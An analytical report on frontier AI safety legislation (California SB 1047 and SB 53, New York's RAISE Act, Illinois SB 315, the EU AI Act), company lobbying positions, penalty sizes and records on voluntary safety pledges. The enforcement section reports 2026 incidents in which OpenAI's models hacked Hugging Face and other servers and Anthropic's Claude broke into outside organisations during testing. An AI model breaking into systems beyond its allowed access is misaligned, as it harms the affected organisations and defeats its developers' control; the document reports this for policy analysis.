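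Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) counts both companies among the bill's opponents. It quotes Google as warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, although a Reuters story in ThePrint credits a similar warning to Meta. Opponents also argued that the cost of compliance would cripple start-ups. This was one of their weaker points, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to expensive modifications of them. The stronger version was that fewer companies might release the free models that start-ups build on. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill on 6 September, while agreeing that efforts to make AI safe were "critical".

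Anthropic changed its position as legislators amended the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support it if legislators made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state penalise a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months on its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It expected a state agency with no experience of building such models to do worse and to write bad practices into law.

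Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would design and publish its own plan, and the state would punish it for having no plan or for lying about it. If defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a terrorist or other third party was also involved. Anthropic pointed out that sceptics about catastrophic risk could accept this rule, because a company that thought a disaster impossible would expect to pay nothing.

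The committee made some of the changes in mid-August. Anthropic (2024) described the result as about halfway between the original bill and its own version. On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. He did not formally endorse the bill, and he still warned about the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

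Elon Musk, who controls xAI, went further, writing on X on 26 August 2024 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The bill required considerably more than the Seoul commitments, which xAI had signed three months earlier.

### OpenAI's two decisions in August 2024

OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute became public eight days apart. The company accepted a voluntary form of outside scrutiny and opposed a compulsory one, but the two differed in several other ways, any of which could explain its different responses.

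The agreement covered one of the six duties, with federal staff testing models and offering feedback. The bill covered all six and added the shutdown and identity checks. The outside scrutiny also differed, because the bill's auditor would have checked compliance rather than tested models.

The level of government was different too, and Kwon based most of his letter on that difference. The announcement of the agreement also mentioned no penalties, whereas the bill let the attorney general sue for civil penalties, damages and court orders. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that technology companies were mainly worried about liability because they were not used to it.

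The bill would also have bound more companies. OpenAI's agreement bound only OpenAI, and Anthropic had a separate one, while the bill would have covered every developer of a sufficiently large model, including Google, Meta and xAI. That should have made the bill more attractive to a company that feared being overtaken by careless rivals. This supports the critics, though only a little if OpenAI was mainly worried about China.

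Together, the two decisions rule out the explanation that OpenAI objected to outsiders examining its models before release. They cannot show whether the company wanted to avoid penalties, regulation by California, or the bill's other duties.

That month, Anthropic signed the same kind of federal agreement as OpenAI, announced on the same day, and sent its favourable letter about the bill on the day that OpenAI sent its hostile one. Both companies were responding to the same two texts, so the texts alone can't explain why OpenAI opposed the bill. They disagreed partly about Congress. Amodei accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. Kwon listed federal bills as a reason for California to hold back. Amodei's doubts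 have held up better, since The Next Web described Congress as still deadlocked in August 2026.

OpenAI's later choices help explain its objections in 2024. In 2026 it testified in favour of SB 315, a state law, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. SB 315 requires annual audits, and the Daily Herald reported that violators face civil penalties. By then, neither state regulation, compulsory audits nor civil penalties were enough to make OpenAI oppose a bill. SB 315 has no shutdown requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists no ban on release among its main duties. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's main objections in 2024 were to the shutdown rule, the release ban and the wider liability. The comparison is loose, because two years had passed and OpenAI may have changed its view of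 the danger or stopped expecting Congress to act.

### How the bills lost their strictest duties

The legislature made some of the changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic requested, but not others. It removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and rules on pricing, as Anthropic had asked. But it kept the identity checks on computing customers, which Anthropic wanted removed, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the emergency.

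Anthropic got most of the rest a year later. SB 53 has the 15-day deadline and no identity checks, and it lets each company decide what its framework contains. Legislators added a compulsory audit in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples.

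But SB 53 is weaker than what Anthropic had recommended. In August 2024 Amodei warned that transparency rules alone could let a company declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He wanted stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators as well. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework, but it has no clause that makes a company with a weak framework more liable after a disaster. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore stronger evidence that the company will accept binding law than that it got the law it thought the danger required.

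New York's RAISE bill followed a similar course. Earlier versions required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and obliged developers to hold back models that posed too high a risk. The signed text does none of this. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the evaluation requirement to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. CSIS found that companies also fought over outside evaluation in Europe, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. The final code lets a company skip it when a new model is similar to one already considered safe, or when the company can't find qualified evaluators.

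Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

OpenAI's position on California's law moved in the same direction, but slowly. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already agreed to work with CAISI and announced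 it would sign the code.

Binding European law backs the EU code in this proposal, but no such law backs an agreement with CAISI, so a developer could have met a legal duty in California by joining a federal arrangement that it was free to leave. SB 53 as enacted contains a much narrower version, under which a state office may accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules. A company that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

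OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring would create a "moat" protecting established companies from newcomers.

### Did only laws that copied company practice pass?

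CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. If so, a company's support for one of these modest laws reveals little about how much it fears AI, because the law requires what the company already does.

SB 53 fits the finding well. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, sought to reassure legislators by writing that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily.

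The Illinois audit requirement is an exception, because annual compliance audits can't have been established practice if the trade groups were right that auditors and methods did not yet exist. Legislators still passed the requirement, with the support of two leading developers.

The failure of SB 1047 is also weak evidence for a general rule about which laws can pass, because both chambers of the legislature passed it and one governor's veto stopped it. Part of Newsom's stated objection was that the bill was too narrow. It covered only the largest models, and he argued that this could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Industry lobbying may have mattered more than this stated reason.

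Even a law that only copies company practice can change a good deal. Anthropic told Newsom's AI working group in 2025 that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy of any kind, "and therefore not all companies do". A law based on what careful companies already do requires little change from them but makes the others catch up. It also stops careful companies from quietly dropping the practice when competition increases, which was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for supporting SB 53. A company that expects to relax its standards later therefore has reason to oppose even a law that matches what it does now.

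Legislators in California and New York both tried and failed to turn the Seoul pledge to withhold dangerous models into a separate legal duty. CSIS thinks provisions like this probably failed because of industry opposition and a fear that they were too prescriptive. The critics' original charge is most accurate for this duty, although the New York record does not show which companies, if any, asked for the change.

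### Federal preemption

A company that dislikes state laws can fight them one by one or ask Congress to override them all, which is called federal preemption. Preemption could serve a developer that wants one strong national rule or one that wants no rule, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, calling the moratorium far too blunt when AI was changing so fast. Congress dropped it, but in December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

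In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state rules. Lehane's August letter asked California for much the same thing. Both proposals would have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement, which makes them better evidence for the critics than the letter against SB 1047. In 2024, OpenAI could say it wanted federal rather than state regulation, but these later proposals offered only an agreement with the federal government and no new federal duty.

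By 2026 the company described its policy as "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Lehane said he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's change of tone: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws, The Next Web reported.

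Anthropic also prefers federal law, but it has not insisted that states wait for it. In endorsing SB 53, it wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." In 2025, the two companies thus differed mostly over what should happen while Congress did nothing. Anthropic wanted state laws, and OpenAI wanted voluntary federal agreements to count in place of state laws.

### Support and opposition by company

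The table below lists the public positions that each company, or in xAI's case its owner, took on the five texts. A dash means the company took no clear position in its own name before the law passed. The California Senate's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53, dated 9 September 2025, includes no frontier developers, although Anthropic endorsed the bill that week. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed RAISE when New York's governor signed it.

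| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | EU code | For / unclear / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned for | For | For | For | Signed | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| OpenAI | Against | Sought another route to compliance | For | For | Signed | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| xAI | For (Musk) | – | – | – | Signed the safety chapter only | 2 / 3 / 0 |
| Google | Against | – | – | – | Signed | 1 / 3 / 1 |
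| Microsoft | Against | – | – | – | Signed | 1 / 3 / 1 |
| Meta | Against | – | – | – | Refused to sign | 0 / 3 / 2 |

The signatures on the EU code are the least informative entries, because the AI Act applies to these companies whether they sign or not. Excluding that column leaves 7 positions in favour, 4 against and 13 unclear. All four positions against are on SB 1047, the bill that went furthest beyond the pledges.

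The 13 unclear entries are not evidence of neutrality, because a company can benefit from its trade group's campaign against a law without putting its own name to it. Eight business groups opposed SB 53, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, also fought SB 315. A trade group's position is a compromise among many members, though, and may not match what any one of them wants.

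## What can happen to a company that breaks each kind of duty?

Suppose a developer has promised the White House to let outsiders red-team its new models, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. The promise is not a contract and carries no stated penalty, but several general laws could still apply. If a statute had required the test, the developer would also face the statute's penalties. The difference between these two risks is the enforcement gap. Critics who treat a preference for promises as evidence of disbelief tend to assume that the gap is wide. Measured in fines, it is wide for SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, but narrow for the laws that California and New York adopted.

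### Sanctions for a broken promise

Bad publicity is the easiest sanction to impose because nobody has to prove anything in court. Wildeford thinks companies take it seriously while officials and the public are watching, but that a company can leave a pledge with few or no repercussions. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, and suffered no obvious commercial harm. Because Google withdrew openly, the episode is better evidence of what happens to a company that leaves a pledge than of what happens to one caught breaking it. A breach also can't cause bad publicity if nobody can see it, as with a breach of the unpublished framework of August 2026.

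The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a promise misleads customers, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. The commission has to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. If a developer still advertised outside testing after abandoning it, it would be easy to show that the statement was likely to mislead. Materiality could be harder to show, since few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to test whether it would help with biological weapons.

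The FTC has often used Section 5 against technology companies that broke privacy promises. It obtained an order against Facebook in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The FTC needed the order first because Section 5 does not generally let it fine a company for a first deception. In 2024 it also brought cases against firms that exaggerated what their AI products could do. There is no well-known case about a promise to guard against catastrophe, and one seems unlikely soon, since the Trump administration called in its July 2025 AI Action Plan for a review of earlier FTC investigations that might burden AI innovation.

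Shareholders can sue if a false statement about safety led them to overpay for their shares. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that was important to investors, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Courts tend to dismiss vague promises as puffery, so a pledge to give a danger "significant attention" would be a poor basis for a suit. A false claim that outsiders had tested a particular model would be a good one. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a claim that it had concealed a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network from investors. A developer that hid an alarming test result could face a similar suit.

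A broken pledge can also help an injured person win a negligence suit, which requires proof that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the harm. The pledge can help prove carelessness. Courts often judge a company by what similar companies do, and Wildeford argues that a voluntary practice can become part of that standard once it is common, even if some companies don't follow it. He cites *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung discuss a developer whose careless work produces a destructive computer worm, and another that fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users. If a terrorist made a pathogen with the untested model, the victims' lawyers could show the jury the company's promise and ask why it had skipped the test. The company might dispute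 causation by replying that the test would have missed the danger.

Industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, though. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, a developer can't excuse weak testing by showing that its rivals test just as little. A company's promise doesn't automatically set its legal standard either. If it did, lawyers would advise against making ambitious promises.

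State legislatures may have made pledges more useful to plaintiffs. SB 53 describes safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, uses nearly the same words. A victim's lawyer could quote either against a developer that had no framework or ignored the one it had, though a court would not have to agree.

A negligence claim requires that someone has suffered harm, so a dangerous model that happens to hurt nobody gives rise to no claim. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is no greater for a disaster that kills a million people than for one just large enough to bankrupt it.

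Government officials can punish a company more quickly than a court can, and they may need no proof that it broke a promise. They can withhold contracts, invitations and help with other agencies. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS does not describe this as punishment for a broken pledge, but it shows how much an administration can do to one developer without any AI safety statute. The same discretion makes this sanction unreliable, because officials can overlook a breach by a company they like or press a company to abandon a promise they dislike.

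### Who can impose a penalty, and for what

The table below compares the penalties in four statutes. The California penalties come from the bill texts reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The New York penalties come from S. 8828, and those for the AI Act come from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | EU AI Act |
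|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general; the financial regulator for registration | European Commission |
| What triggers the main penalty | A violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or that poses an imminent threat to public safety | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking one's own framework | The same four failures as SB 53 | Breaking the Act's rules, intentionally or negligently, or refusing information, access or a requested measure |
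| Maximum | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% for later violations; also damages, with no fixed limit | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Private right to sue | Only for employees, over retaliation | Only for employees, over retaliation | None | None in the article on fines |

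SB 1047 would have set large penalties but limited them to serious cases. A developer that failed to publish its safety plan, but whose model endangered nobody, would not have owed the 10% penalty. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order publication. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how well the developer followed its own plan and how that plan compared with those of similar developers. The bill would thus have written into statute that courts can use voluntary practice as evidence.

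SB 53 sets small penalties for failures, even if they hurt no one. It does not define a "violation", so a company that ignored its framework for six months might owe $1 million once or many times over. The penalty section covers only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section sets no fine if they don't.

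Legislators in both states cut the maximum penalties before the laws took effect. California lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, one of the amendments that narrowed the bill, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

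New York, unlike California, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers facts such as ownership and contact details, so the requirement is much closer to registration than to a licence that depends on safety.

The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also consider commitments the company made under a code of practice, so signing one voluntarily has some legal effect.

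### Enforcement so far

The Commission has gone furthest in using its new powers, but has not yet fined anyone under them. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

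This episode includes a voluntary and a compulsory version of the same duty. The companies could decide what to put in the first set of documents, but under Article 101, an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, even if the company did nothing wrong in the underlying incident.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It may open formal investigations that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The outcome is hard to predict because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the Act goes that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the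 same question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, Europe's large fines may not apply to a loss of control inside a laboratory, one of the dangers developers warn about most.

Florida, which is not among the states whose frontier laws are compared here, has made the most drastic request. On 28 September 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for an emergency order against OpenAI. He argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. According to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*, the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT.

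Florida Attorney General Uthmeier requested an emergency order to restrict ChatGPT. He cited harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The request followed a lawsuit that summer over ChatGPT's alleged connection to a mass shooting (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

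Courts are cautious about stopping a business before a trial, so such an order is much harder to get than to request. But Uthmeier's request shows that a developer can face a demand to stop work even if no frontier safety statute applies to it. Wildeford gives a smaller example of an old law applied to AI. Under a 1991 law, the Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million for using a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The fine was six times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

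The American frontier laws have produced much less. SB 1047 never took effect, and New York cannot enforce RAISE until January 2027. The state's financial regulator will then receive incident reports and may pass them to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026, but there is no well-known case of it doing so.

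### How much the fines would hurt

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, according to its securities filing of 2 November. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The earlier $10 million maximum would have equaled about 78 minutes.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. For a developer with a turnover of, say, $40 billion, it comes to $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the SB 53 maximum. Under SB 1047, if a model cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, before any damages.

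A company deciding whether to break a rule also has to consider its chance of avoiding a penalty. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority discovers the breach, proves it and collects. The table below multiplies the maximum fines by three possible values of that chance, using the same $40 billion turnover and $1 billion training cost.

| Maximum fine | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
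|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| RAISE, later violation: $3 million | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| SB 1047, first violation: $100 million | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| EU AI Act: $1.2 billion | $12 million | $120 million | $600 million |

Suppose that skipping a required test lets the developer release a model early and earn an extra $12 million. A company that cares only about money will run the test if the expected penalty is larger than that gain. If *F* is the fine, *G* is the gain and *p* is the chance of paying the fine, this means *pF* > *G*, or *p* > *G*/*F*. Under the EU Act, any chance above 1% is enough to deter the company. Under SB 1047, the chance would have to be above 12%, and the company would owe the penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a single fine can never be enough,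 because a company certain to pay $1 million would still gain $11 million.

These are maximum fines, and authorities often impose less. A company that commits several violations could owe more under the American laws, but fines under SB 53 would exceed the $12 million gain only after more than twelve violations, each fined the full amount.

So fear of fines cannot explain why a large developer would resist SB 53 or RAISE. Even for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The reduction from $10 million is rather odd, because neither amount would trouble a company the size of Google. Anyone who pushed for the cut on behalf of the largest developers either expected many violations or was mainly bargaining. The cut may have mattered more to smaller companies.

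Under SB 1047, by contrast, penalties would have grown with the cost of training the model, and the attorney general could also have sought ordinary and punitive damages with no fixed limit. A company could therefore have opposed the bill for financial reasons, whatever it believed about catastrophe.

Critics could reply that a developer that intends to keep its promises should expect to pay almost nothing in fines under any of these laws, so one that worries about large fines may expect to break the rules. This argument is stronger for a precise duty, such as reporting an incident within 15 days, than for a vague one, such as taking "reasonable care". Honest companies can also make mistakes, and they may disagree with an inexperienced or hostile regulator about what a vague duty requires. Anthropic had trouble interpreting even its own safety framework when it first used it.

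### What else a law can do

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's emails, test results and sworn testimony before trial, a process called discovery. Injured people can already use discovery in a negligence case. A statute like SB 53 lets the attorney general sue and obtain the same material when nobody has been hurt. If a company publicly described a risk as low while its own researchers called it high, publication of those records could cost it far more than $1 million. Discovery could also provide direct evidence of what executives believe about catastrophic risk, which critics now have to infer from lobbying.

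Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general. They can sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. None of the companies' pledges to governments gives employees a comparable right.

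Court orders can be much more expensive than fines. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so an order that stopped all its sales for one day could cost it about 185 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. An order against a single new model would cost less, but a delay of several weeks could still be serious when competition is close. SB 1047 would have explicitly let the attorney general seek injunctions. SB 53's penalty section mentions only fines, but California's general Unfair Competition Law allows court orders against unlawful business practices, and the attorney general might try to use it against a company that violates SB 53. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

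Law also limits a company's freedom to abandon its commitments. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, but only publicly, while SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have applied however the developer rewrote its plan. Because SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, it may also encourage companies to write vague ones, with promises such as to "consider" outside testing, which are almost impossible to break.

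SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a large developer that falsely told the public it had kept its White House promise to red-team a model for such risks could now owe a penalty in California, although the promise is still voluntary. The ban could in principle also apply to exaggeration, such as an executive warning that the company's current models might cause a catastrophe while privately thinking this was nonsense. It would probably not cover general predictions about future AI.

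Finally, a mild law can be the first step towards a stricter one. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from January 2027. New York's regulator must publish yearly reports from 2028, including any changes it recommends to that state's law. Illinois has already gone further than either state by requiring outside audits. A company could reasonably oppose a law with trivial fines if it expected the next version to be much tougher.

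The record so far only partly supports that fear. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. California and New York also both reduced their fines by 90% before anyone had to pay one.

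## Have the companies kept promises that no one can enforce?

A developer that believed a precaution was vital would take it without being forced. For example, a company that thinks criminals could use its best model to make a biological weapon has reason to guard the model even if no law requires it. The companies' record on their own promises is therefore a more direct test of their beliefs than their lobbying, which also depends on what they think of California or Congress.

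The test works best for precautions that help no matter what rivals do. Guarding a model closes one route for criminals even if every other developer is careless, whereas a developer that pauses alone may let someone else build the same thing first. A company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still break a promise to pause, but it would have much more trouble explaining why it left its models unguarded. An observer learns less from kept promises, since a company may test its models only because customers expect it to.

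### The White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording. The promise to red-team, for example, became three indicators: whether the company attacked its own models, whether outsiders also did, and whether the tests covered all the listed dangers.

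A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's score is the percentage it earned of the 30 available points.

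The companies' average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5% in one version and 44.6% in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the commitments described. If they are right, the scores partly measure what the companies would have done without the commitments.

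The results for particular promises varied even more than the results for companies:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws (at least one of two measures) | 8 |
| Secure model weights (at least one of three measures) | 5 |
| Red-team for every listed danger | 2 |
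| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers on the White House list, which were the dangers closest to catastrophe. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies received those points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images.

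Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points. The main text of the conference version gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies earned nothing and none earned all three points. The other five could then have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

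The main weakness of the study is that a company that kept a promise without publishing the evidence scored the same as one that broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. The problem is worst for security, because a company that describes its defences in detail helps the people trying to get past them. A zero may mean that a company has no defences, or that it sensibly keeps them secret. Some of the 11 also do little model development of their own and have few weights to protect.

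Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed each of the three security measures, so the others could probably say more without harm. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the other companies chose not to disclose more. The 17% is good evidence that the public cannot check this promise, but not that the developers neglected it.

The researchers also scored generously by giving credit for a minimal step even when the rest of a company's conduct went against the commitment. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear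 to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments listed that danger. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying.

Even OpenAI's 83% does not mean its tests were thorough. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

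The scores also do not separate the companies that opposed binding law from the one that leaned towards it. In the conference version, OpenAI (83%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), which all opposed SB 1047, did about as well as Anthropic (80%). Meta, which also opposed the bill, scored 67%. Five companies are too few to prove much, but if opposing the bill were a sign of indifference to safety, one would expect a wider gap.

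### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the deadline. xAI produced only a draft, which covered future models it was not yet developing. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took until August.

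By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The number was still 12 in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version for *Silent Revision* (2026). The other eight had missed the deadline by more than a year and a half, or by less if they signed late, and no government penalised them. The leading American developers all met the deadline, at least in form.

Having a framework is an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

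The comparison is harsh on a new industry, because these industries have had decades to work out their rules. But a company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors, so newness can't explain that gap. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

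Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful developer with a badly written framework would score poorly. Their most important finding for the argument about belief is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. In those cases, the absence of known violations is little evidence that it has.

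### Access for government testers

After the Bletchley summit, Britain expected to test new models before their release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to that access, while three other leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not. Critics treated this as a broken promise, but the published summary of the summit committed the companies to less than British ministers had announced.

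Access to unreleased models improved within months. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But in 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had made available about three weeks before publishing a safety summary.

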